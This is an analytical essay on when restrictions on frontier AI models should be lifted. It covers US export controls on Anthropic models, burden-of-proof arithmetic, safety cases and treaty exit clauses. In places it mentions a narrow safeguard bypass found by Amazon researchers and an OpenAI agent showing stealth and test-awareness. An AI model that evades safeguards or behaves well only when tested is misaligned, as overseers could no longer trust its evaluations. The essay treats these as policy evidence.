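Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to act as it did. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau can use to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out his two legal grounds. One was a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, a power Commerce had apparently never used. The other was a rule against diverting goods to military intelligence in particular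 countries. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave concern about such diversion a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person worldwide.

A deeper problem is that a user of a hosted model sends it text and gets text back, but never receives the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau had advised that remote access to software was not an export. The government might reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. The same regulations let companies give foreigners in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work out the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued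 on June 23.

These doubts also matter for conditional relaxation, because a court could strike down a restriction without anyone having found that the danger has passed. An authority whose legal power is in doubt also has a reason to settle quickly, whatever the evidence shows.

Members of Congress objected mostly to the procedure. Kessler told them that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules for everybody. Mayer Brown suggested such a rule, in which Commerce, once it knew which technical features worried it, could publish a control that listed them. Developers would then know what brings a model under control, and so what would take it out. Kessler did not think that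 more regulation "equates to more national security".

### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a gentler procedure. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

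The 30 days limit only the government's access period, so the wait before a public release can be longer. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) explains that the next step is a limited release to trusted partners. The order sets no time limit on that step and doesn't say what would end it. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a developer can legally end the limited release at any time. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the order's procedure, and after June 12 they had good reason to believe him.

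OpenAI was the first to face this choice, before the procedure existed. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed. About 20 partners got access at first, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).

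In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called this a short-term step that should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders. OpenAI had also found that the model fell below the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework. It planned a general release "in the coming weeks" but named no test that the model had to pass first.

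### The process since August

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was ready but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Before a model is widely released, the framework's tests assess what it could do for an attacker, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House did not disclose which measures it would use or when companies would start, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who is allowed to read it.

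The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since developers could train their models to do well on published questions. That reason doesn't apply to the pass mark or to how long officials may take. The White House planned to discuss the framework with industry on August 4, so the largest developers may know more than the public does. They could use that knowledge to prepare, but it wouldn't help outsiders tell whether the government is keeping its word.

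In April, defenders mostly had to wait for an invitation to use Anthropic's most capable models. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and those who qualify face less blocking.

### The six questions

| | Anthropic's restriction | Commerce's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Good enough safeguards, with no measure | None stated publicly |
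| Judge | Anthropic | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Evidence | Tests that Anthropic chose | New classifier, CAISI's tests and Anthropic's promises, with no stated standard of proof |
| Default | Restriction continues | Restriction continues |
| Automatic relaxation | No | No |
| Reversible | Yes, for hosted access | Yes, and Lutnick reserved the right |

Only the last row is much reassurance to people who feared a premature release. Both models ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so Anthropic could correct a mistake in June, as it proved by switching them off within hours. If the weights had been published, the same vagueness about the condition would have been much more dangerous.

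Discretion did keep both restrictions short. Anthropic's lasted nine weeks and the government's 18 days. It also let officials use evidence that nobody had in April, such as Amazon's report. A rigid condition written then might have kept Fable 5 available even if the bypass had turned out to be serious, or kept it unavailable long after Anthropic had fixed the problem. Officials could also reopen access in steps as they learned more.

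The government acted surprisingly fast, given that regulators usually get more blame for accidents than for delay. The most likely reason is that this delay was so visible. By its own count, Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, who all lost access on the same evening. Security experts protested within two days, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". A small developer with an unreleased model could not count on similar public pressure and might wait much longer.

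The drawback was that nobody knew what standard to meet. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had put its safeguards through thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US government, and the order came anyway. The episode made good safeguards look like a less reliable way to get a model released, which weakens the incentive to build them. It may also have strengthened the incentive to stay on good terms with officials. That could produce some of the same safety work, such as early testing, but it rewards whatever is wanted by whoever is in office.

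Anthropic concluded that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act. It has begun drafting a severity score for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it lets attackers do more than existing tools allow, works for more kinds of attack, takes less effort to use, or is easier to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion, and Lutnick would have had to explain why he was acting anyway. But Anthropic proposed the score to guide how developers respond, and it has not suggested a level at which a government should impose or lift a restriction.

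## Who has to prove what before a restriction is lifted

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had shown that the models were safe enough or officials had been unable to show that they were too dangerous. Evidence about what an AI system might do is usually inconclusive, so whether a restriction is lifted or stays in force can depend on who has to prove what.

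### Burden, standard and evidence

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, while the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. People often confuse the two. Both are separate from the duty to produce evidence, which determines who must present some evidence to avoid losing by default.

American courts set the burden of proof (who must prove a claim) separately from the standard of proof (how strong the proof must be). Kaplow (2011) explains in *Burden of Proof* that a plaintiff in a civil case must usually show that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The accuser bears the burden in both cases. In some jurisdictions, a defendant who claims self-defence must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim.

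A regulator could make a developer hand over all its test results while still having to prove that the model is dangerous. Hay and Spier (1997) argue that placing the burden of proof well can minimise what the parties spend on gathering evidence. The developer has the model, the usage records and the staff who know how both work, so it can usually produce evidence most cheaply. But that doesn't mean the developer should lose whenever the evidence leaves room for doubt.

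### How low the risk has to be

Suppose relaxing a restriction brings society a benefit *B* but leads, with probability *p*, to an accident that causes a loss *L*. The expected loss is *p* × *L*. Relaxing is worthwhile when this is less than *B*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *B*/*L*. In the earlier worked example, the benefit is 50 and the loss is 2,000, so the threshold is 2.5 per cent.

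Under the rule, the only options are relaxing now or not relaxing at all. But if a month of further testing would settle the matter and little would be lost by waiting, waiting may be better even when the risk looks slightly lower than 2.5 per cent. Also, only the risk that relaxation adds is relevant. If criminals are about to get an equally capable model from somebody else, keeping this one restricted prevents less harm, and the case for relaxing is stronger.

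### Sixty trials without a failure

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model runs 60 trials. Each simulates a general release, with skilled attackers trying to cause the kind of accident the restriction is meant to prevent. None of the attackers succeeds.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 60 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance is about 4.6 per cent for a failure rate of 5 per cent, which would make the result surprising, but 22 per cent for a failure rate of 2.5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the trials therefore rule out only failure rates above about 5 per cent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut for surgeons who have not yet seen an adverse event with a procedure, which is to divide 3 by the number of patients to get the highest plausible rate.

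If the developer must show that the failure rate is below 2.5 per cent, the restriction stays, because the developer does not have the roughly 119 failure-free trials it would need. The restriction is lifted if the regulator must instead show that the rate is above 2.5 per cent, because there are no failures to cite as evidence.

The burden of proof would still decide the case if a few attacks had succeeded. To prove at 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is above 2.5 per cent, the regulator would need at least five successful attacks in the 60 trials. With four or fewer, neither side could prove its case. Four would suggest a rate of nearly 7 per cent and an expected loss of 133, far more than the benefit of 50, yet a regulator that bore the burden would have to allow the model's release.

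Changing the standard of proof changes how much testing the developer needs:

| Confidence required that the rate is below 2.5 per cent | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 28 |
| 80 per cent | 64 |
| 90 per cent | 91 |
| 95 per cent | 119 |
| 99 per cent | 182 |

A high standard can block a model that should be released. If the model's true failure rate is 1 per cent, society would gain from its release, but the model has only a 30 per cent chance of getting through 119 trials without a failure. The rules could let the developer continue after one failure, but it would then need 188 trials in total.

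### How sure is sure enough?

The 95 per cent standard is a convention with no particular connection to what is at stake. Kaplow argues that, if the aim is to maximise social welfare, the strength of evidence required should depend on how much harm a rule deters and how much useful activity it discourages. Traditional legal standards largely leave out both factors.

The earlier worked example shows how much the answer can depend on the official's starting belief. The risk was 1 per cent if the developer had met the condition and 5 per cent if not. Society loses 50 if the official relaxes the restriction by mistake and 30 if the official keeps it by mistake. An official who cares only about society should therefore relax it once the lower risk is more than 62.5 per cent likely. If the official starts by thinking the two risks equally likely, 60 clean trials raise the probability of the lower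 risk to about 92 per cent, and the official should relax the restriction. If the official starts by thinking the lower risk only 10 per cent likely, the same trials raise that probability to about 57 per cent, and the official should keep the restriction.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues generally for stating all the available information openly, including beliefs held before the trials, and for using the whole range of uncertainty. It warns that using the upper end of a 95 per cent range to be cautious can backfire when somebody uses that number to make a decision.

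That is good advice for a single well-meaning official, but it is a weaker basis for a credible promise, because an official who wants to refuse can always claim to have been pessimistic from the start. A requirement of 119 clean trials wastes some information, but the developer knows what to aim for and anyone can check whether it has met the requirement. If the authority wants a lower standard, it can announce a smaller number of trials.

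### Why AI tests prove less than the arithmetic suggests

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Tests of AI systems strain both assumptions.

If the 60 trials consist of six attack techniques, each tried ten times, and each technique gives the same result every time, the developer effectively has only six trials. Six clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 39 per cent. The same dependence makes real accidents more likely, because an attacker who finds a working technique can share it with everyone else.

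Real attackers also try things that testers haven't thought of. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower way around its safeguards. The testers' result was correct, but it didn't address what worried officials.

A capable model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites the stealth and situational awareness (a system's grasp of its own circumstances) that an OpenAI agent showed in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. If a model behaves well only in tests, running more of the same tests will not show how it behaves outside them.

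### Three legal models

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first produce evidence that it is safe and effective. If the evidence falls short, the company cannot sell the drug. Companies already had to supply evidence of safety before 1962, but an application then took effect automatically if the Food and Drug Administration did not object in time. Since 1962, the default has been that a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it.

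Drug trials come closer than AI tests to satisfying the statistical assumptions, since one patient's reaction usually tells you little about the next patient's. Even so, a trial of 3,000 people in which nobody suffers a particular side effect rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. The burden of proof also matters after approval, because whoever has to prove a harm will lose if the trial fails to prove it. INHN's *Potential sampling error in an RCT* explains that a trial that is too small may fail to prove that a drug caused a harm even when it did.

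International food law handles uncertainty differently, by requiring the government that wants a restriction to produce the evidence. Under the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), a country may not normally maintain a health restriction on imports without sufficient scientific evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows the country to restrict imports provisionally, using whatever relevant information is available, but it must seek the information needed to assess the risk more objectively and review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time".

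In *EC–Biotech*, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops under these rules. *Precaution as an Autonomous Right in the SPS Agreement* (Oliva, 2006) reports that the panel treated Article 5.7 as a right. A country that challenges a provisional restriction must therefore show that the restriction fails at least one of four requirements: the evidence is insufficient, the restriction is based on available information, the government is seeking more information, and the government reviews the restriction within a reasonable time. The challenger must also show that the restriction lacks a proper risk assessment, but it does not have to prove that the food is safe.

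The panel found that Europe had operated an unofficial moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003 and had unduly delayed decisions on 24 of the 27 products at issue (WTO 2006). It also ruled against bans that individual European countries had imposed on products the EU had already approved. According to a report carried by Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of trade campaigners, these countries could not rely on Article 5.7 because the EU's own assessments had found little or no risk. Continued public worry did not make the evidence insufficient.

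This model is attractive for AI because officials could act quickly on thin evidence but would have to find out whether they were right. Lutnick's letter of June 12 imposed no such duty on his department. The agreement also obliges a government to explain a restriction if an affected exporter's government asks and no international standard supports the restriction. An exporting country bears the burden of objectively demonstrating that its own safety measures protect people equally well, but if it does so, the importing country must accept those measures and relax its restriction.

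Enforcement was slow, however, and a similar wait would outlast many AI restrictions. The complaint dated from May 2003 and the ruling from September 2006. IISD notes that the panel made no recommendation about the moratorium because Europe had approved a genetically modified sweet maize in 2004. In December 2010, the EU counted 34 authorisations since the panel's establishment, while the United States complained that there had been none since August (WTO, 2010).

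Anti-dumping law goes further and makes the restriction lapse by default. An anti-dumping duty is an extra tariff on goods that foreign firms sell below their normal value. Under Article 11.3 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, the duty ends after five years unless the authority finds in a review that ending it would likely lead to continued or renewed dumping and injury to domestic industry. Formally, the authority has to justify keeping the restriction.

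In practice, the side that has to justify keeping a restriction usually succeeds. Bown, Erbahar and Zanardi (2021), in *Global value chains and the removal of trade protection*, studied duties due to expire in ten economies between 2000 and 2013. Governments removed 37 per cent of them, or 50 per cent in a fuller sample that includes cases the main analysis had to leave out. In the main sample, the share removed was 48 per cent in the EU, 30 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in Turkey. American duties lasted 12 years on average.

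Counts from the US International Trade Commission (USITC) suggest that whether a duty is lifted depends heavily on who takes part in the review. *Five-Year ("Sunset") Review Status* (USITC, 2008) covers ordinary reviews that began between 2000 and September 2008. In 24 cases, no domestic firm responded and the duties lapsed. The Commission kept the duty in all 29 expedited reviews, a short form it generally uses when the foreign side has not responded adequately. In full reviews, where both sides usually take part, it ended 37 duties and kept 112. Moore (2004) concluded that an American industry that wants a duty extended will very probably get the extension. The pattern was still visible on November 20, 2026, when the USITC (2026) found grounds for keeping duties on steel nails from five countries.

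Part of the reason is that the authority must show only that dumping and injury are "likely" to continue or return, and it decides for itself whether it has done so. *United States Antidumping Measures on Oil Country Tubular Goods (OCTG) from Mexico* describes a review of duties on Mexican steel pipe for oil wells. One producer's recent dumping margin had been zero, but the US Commerce Department predicted a margin of 21.7 per cent, the rate from the original investigation, and the duties stayed. *United States Sunset Reviews of Antidumping Measures on Oil Country Tubular Goods* discusses a similar case from Argentina and argues that lenient WTO rulings had made these reviews virtually meaningless.

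That is a little overstated, since some renewals were presumably justified and there was no general time limit before 1995. An earlier study that Bown and colleagues cite found that the five-year rule made duties end sooner, mostly in countries that had recently begun using them. Still, putting the burden of proof on the authority constrains it much less than it seems to if the standard is low and the authority itself decides whether it has met the standard.

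### The case for putting the burden on developers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows an argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a case about French nuclear tests. When a threat may be irreversible and the party causing it holds most of the information, that party should have to show the threat is acceptable. If the regulator bore the burden instead, a developer could get a restriction lifted by keeping quiet or by skipping tests that might go badly.

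*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) examines when regulators can rely on this kind of shift to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Its central theorem requires the unacceptable models to form a credal set, which roughly means that a mixture of two unacceptable models must also be unacceptable. A cap on the failure rate meets this condition, because switching at random between two models that both fail too often produces a system that fails too often. A rule requiring equal error rates for men and women does not, because mixing a model biased against men with one biased against women can cancel out the biases. Relaxation conditions that cap a rate of harm are therefore better suited to placing the burden of proof on developers.

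Developers can meet such a burden mainly through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A safety case breaks a broad claim ("releasing this model will not cause a serious cyberattack") into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each, so a critic can identify which step fails.

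*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites AI safety cases that use several kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model isn't capable of the harm. A control argument is that monitoring and other outside limits would prevent the harm even if the model attempted it. Other cases rest on safeguards against misuse. An inability argument could never succeed for the flaw-finding model, whose ability is the reason for the restriction. Its developer would have to argue from safeguards, or from patches that have made the ability less dangerous.

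In aviation, people presume a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where people assume a deployment is acceptable until something goes wrong, and recommends the aviation approach for high-stakes systems. It also recommends that rule-writers state from the start what evidence will count and how much is enough. Otherwise, when the burden of proof is on the developer, the regulator can keep asking for more evidence indefinitely.

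### The case against

A developer can run enough trials without a failure to show that a model's failure rate is probably below some figure, but no number of trials can prove that the rate is zero. A burden of proof is therefore fair only if the authority names the figure. Requiring proof that a model will never deceive anyone amounts to a permanent ban, which is what Barnett worried a pause would become.

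For the strongest models, even a realistic burden of proof may be too heavy to meet at present. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* predicts that inability arguments will stop working for these models. It also says that no known case shows a model to be safe in every setting because it is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the aims its developers intended. The paper argues that one of Google DeepMind's inability cases was a control case, because it assumed oversight, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get.

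That creates a problem for smaller firms that build on other companies' models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that these firms may not have enough access to a model to make it safe, and may accidentally disable its safety features. Asking them for a full safety case could leave the market to the few companies that train the models. A programme of 119 realistic trials also costs about the same however many customers a firm has. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) observes that some large technology companies have welcomed AI regulation. One would expect this if they wanted to shut out rivals, though it doesn't prove that they do.

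As a partial remedy, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* recommends that developers supply safety evidence that customers can use in their own safety cases, as parts suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects developers to compete on the quality of their safety cases, which could reduce the work left to their customers. But it acknowledges that such cases are hard to make for general-purpose models, whose abilities interact, and that governments need experts who can check them. If the government can't assess a safety case critically, a developer can meet its burden of proof just by writing a long document.

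A duty merely to produce evidence is much easier to defend. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that documentation rules usually cost less than substantive limits, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to risk assessments and staged releases. The information might lead to stricter rules, as critics fear, but legislators would still have to decide that the evidence justified them.

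### Different burdens for different dangers

The burden of proof need not be the same for every capability. If an accident would cost 200 instead of 2,000, relaxing is worthwhile at any risk below 25 per cent, and 11 clean trials are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below that threshold. If an accident would cost 200,000, the threshold falls to 0.025 per cent and the developer needs about 12,000 clean trials, but nobody is likely to run that many realistic simulations of a general release. For the most serious dangers, trials alone will rarely settle the question, so the outcome will usually depend on who bears the burden of proof.

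This is a reason to put the burden on the developer when the possible harm is catastrophic or irreversible, and on the authority when the possible harm is modest. The strong version of the precautionary principle likewise requires whoever creates a grave threat to show that it is acceptable, while the weaker version, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes it, only permits officials to restrict before they have proof. The burden should also be lighter for hosted access than for published weights, because officials can limit the damage from a mistaken approval by withdrawing access.

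An authority can sort cases by presumption. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that models trained with very large amounts of computing power pose systemic risk, but lets a provider argue otherwise.

The burden of proof can also shift over time. An authority might restrict the flaw-finding model on limited evidence, as Article 5.7 allows for food, and give the developer a list of trials it must pass. Once the developer has passed them, the authority would need specific evidence of danger, such as a working bypass, to keep the restriction. This protects the developer from repeated demands for more tests and still lets the authority respond to new evidence.

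Shifting the burden of proof on a fixed date, whatever the parties have done, is riskier. A developer that expects the authority to bear the burden from January has a reason to withhold bad results until then. The countdown should therefore pause while the developer has yet to submit required evidence, but continue if the authority causes the delay.

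## Criteria written in advance

An authority can settle much of the argument over what counts as proof by writing down, before anyone has the evidence, which result would lead it to loosen the restriction. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department did this for the Mythos-class models.

### The parts of a criterion

A usable criterion has five parts: a quantity, a threshold, somebody to measure it, a period over which the result must hold, and a consequence. Here is an invented one for the flaw-finding model:

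> The developer will open the model to all customers within 14 days after the national cybersecurity agency finds, in three consecutive monthly counts, that at least 90 per cent of the critical flaws reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier have a released patch.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of critical flaws, reported more than 90 days earlier, that have a released patch |
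| Threshold | At least 90 per cent |
| Measurer | The national cybersecurity agency |
| Period | Three monthly counts in a row |
| Consequence | The developer opens the model to all customers within 14 days |

The 90-day cut-off stops each new batch of reports from lowering the share, but it doesn't make the criterion easy to meet. Even if each of the 629 patches that Anthropic knew of by November 2 had fixed one of the 1,596 flaws it had reported by May 22, only 39 per cent of those flaws, across all severities, would have been patched.

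Requiring three monthly counts in a row above 90 per cent reduces the risk that a counting error opens the model. Suppose the true share is just under 90 per cent, but errors push the count over the line one month in five. A rule based on a single count would then open the model wrongly 20 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for three in a row, provided that one month's error doesn't carry over into the next. The longer period can also delay an opening that is justified. If the true share is just above 90 per cent and the count comes out above the line four months in five, the developer has only about an even chance of passing in the first three months.

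Naming the agency stops the developer from assessing its own work, but the agency could then keep the model restricted by not publishing a count. A careful drafter would specify what happens in that case, for instance that an auditor named in advance takes over.

The consequence in this example is automatic. The alternative is a duty to decide, under which reaching 90 per cent would require the developer to announce within, say, 30 days whether it will release the model, and why. The developer could then consider evidence that nobody foresaw, but it could also find an excuse not to release the model.

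Publishing any criterion invites gaming. Companies will work to satisfy its wording regardless of its purpose, and Finke adds that people who want the restriction to stay may work just as hard to keep the criterion from being met.

### A ban until scientists agree

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

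These phrases point to two quantities, agreement among scientists and support among the public, and it is fairly clear that enough of both would end the ban. But the Statement doesn't specify a threshold, who would do the measuring, or over what period. It also leaves open which scientists count, what to ask them, and whether one good poll would be enough.

A 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite shows how much the missing threshold matters. Researchers at leading AI conferences answered a question about a future in which AI outperforms humans at every task. Of these respondents, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and about 62 per cent saw a smaller chance. Suppose the second group counts as agreeing that superintelligence would be safe. Scientists would then have met their half of the condition two years before the Statement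 existed if "consensus" means 60 per cent of surveyed experts, but would have been 28 percentage points short if it means 90 per cent.

Most signatories would presumably reject this reading, because a 9 per cent chance of extinction is not what they mean by safe. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance unacceptable. Lowering the line from 10 per cent to 1 per cent could only reduce the share who agree, and the 60 per cent test, which passed by just 2 points, might well fail. The survey question also matches the Statement's wording poorly, since it asked how things would turn out, not whether developers would know how to keep control. Whoever chooses the question, the line and the percentage who must agree therefore decides whether the ban ends.

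The Statement is a petition, not a draft law. People who disagree about 60 or 90 per cent can all sign it, and that may help a campaign more than precision would. They will have to settle the disagreement when somebody has to decide whether the ban is over, and by then each side will know which number suits it. Detailed drafting doesn't necessarily prevent this. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, drafted a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, yet its exit terms also rely on a consensus among experts.

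### How treaties end

Finke's study of how an agreement to limit frontier AI should end addresses the problem most directly. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model, while a few states with much weaker AI industries have not signed. No signatory can switch off another's data centres, so the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage a state's reputation. Relaxing the agreement means raising the cap, probably in several steps.

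Finke looked for precedents in arms control and environmental law. The arms agreements in the survey are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arsenals and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The environmental ones are the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, with its Montreal Protocol, and the Paris Agreement on climate. None of these agreements includes criteria for ending it once it has achieved its purpose.

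Apart from a few expiry dates, these treaties instead have rules for a state that wants to leave. Several of the arms treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not accept that it has left. A party can leave the Paris Agreement without giving a reason, but it must wait three years after the agreement takes effect and then give a year's notice. The United States has done so twice. Like Karnofsky's escape clause for AI developers, these rules depend on whether a party still wants to be bound, which may have little to do with whether the danger has passed.

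This survey is weaker evidence against written criteria than it may seem, because most of these treaties have permanent aims. Drafters of a ban on biological weapons, for example, didn't need to say when such weapons would become acceptable again. The treaties therefore offer negotiators of a temporary AI cap little to copy, but they don't show that written criteria have failed.

### Finke's tests and ratings

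Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four tests. A condition is accurate if it captures whether people have dealt with the risks, even when somebody is trying to manipulate it. It is verifiable if all parties can tell when it has been met, using evidence they trust. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out. Without one, the state is more likely to cheat. Finally, a condition has precedent if similar ones have worked in earlier agreements.

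The study rates seven types of condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
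| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

If the treaty set no condition for ending, it would normally end only if every party consented. International law also excuses a state after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks an outside state coming close to overtaking the signatories might qualify. A time limit is simple, but developers who expect the restrictions to lapse can use the wait to prepare a rapid expansion.

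A condition based on incidents would depend on the harm done by AI systems already in use. Finke concedes that a low number of incidents under a cap is weak evidence of what would happen without one. Another condition would be the creation of a global project that puts frontier development under the signatories' joint control, so that they could balance progress against safety without racing each other. This would require a degree of cooperation that may have no precedent, and any state whose membership was essential could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

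Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope. Finke sketches several ways to judge it. A council of experts could vote, or the parties could list unsolved technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and raise the cap when researchers solve them. The parties could also require a capable model that withstands a set amount of attack, a capable model whose every output researchers can explain, or a published plan from each government for handling job losses and international tension.

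All these ratings are judgements, labelled a "qualitative assessment" in the study, and some are easy to dispute. The option of having no condition scores low for precedent in the text but medium in the table. The incident condition scores high for verifiability, but medium would be more consistent with Finke's observation that it may be unclear whether a system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer caused the harm. The withdrawal clause's low score for verifiability is right if the parties have to verify the extraordinary event, but anyone can verify that a state has given notice. The single rating for preparedness covers very different things. It is much easier to check whether a model survived a set number of hours of attack than whether experts agree that AI is safe, but surviving the attack is weaker evidence about the overall danger.

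The weight given to each test matters as much as the ratings. Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments take AI about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. If a high rating is worth 3 points, a medium 2 and a low 1, and all tests count equally, the fixed time limit scores highest with 9, and preparedness is one of three conditions with 8. If the tests instead count four, three, two and one times in Finke's order, preparedness scores highest with 23, and the time limit gets 19. Finke doesn't add up scores like this, and nobody should take the totals seriously, but they suggest that governments less worried about AI would choose the fixed time limit based on the same ratings.

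### Five years to write the conditions

Finke's recommendation combines several of the seven types. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft the relaxation conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social upheaval. The parties would then have to accept the conditions, because Finke expects some governments to be more worried than others and wants to avoid conditions that are too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

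A party could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which an outside state obtains enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, and the signatories would want to be free to respond by the time it was finished. If no outside state could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

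The ozone regime is the model for writing the conditions later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. A good reason to copy this is that the first years of a cap would show how fast safety research moves under it, which nobody knows today. But Finke would impose the restriction at the start and postpone only the conditions for lifting it, whereas the ozone negotiators postponed the restriction itself. For up to five years, a developer would not know which safeguards would count, so it would have much less reason to pay for any.

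Another weak point is that the cap ends by default. Both the conditions and an extension need agreement, so a government that wants the cap to end can reject every draft and wait. (Finke suggests, as a variation, that agreement among a subset of the signatories could be enough.) The parties could write a provisional criterion at the start that would apply unless they agreed on a better one. It would probably be a bad criterion, but it would give developers something to aim at, and a government could no longer end the cap just by refusing to agree.

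### The Bank of England's 7 per cent

No AI restriction with a precise written criterion for relaxing it has yet reached its end, so the best evidence on how such criteria hold up over time comes from other areas of policy. In August 2013, the Bank of England announced that it did not intend to raise its main interest rate from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent. This promise had the same structure as a conditional restriction, because it tied a policy to a measured condition.

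The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) contains all five parts of a criterion. The quantity was the headline unemployment rate, the threshold was 7 per cent, and the period was three months, because the headline rate is a three-month average. The figures came from the official Labour Force Survey, not from the committee that sets interest rates. The consequence was a duty to decide, because the Bank called 7 per cent a "threshold" and not a "trigger". Once unemployment reached 7 per cent, the committee would reconsider the interest rate but might well leave it unchanged.

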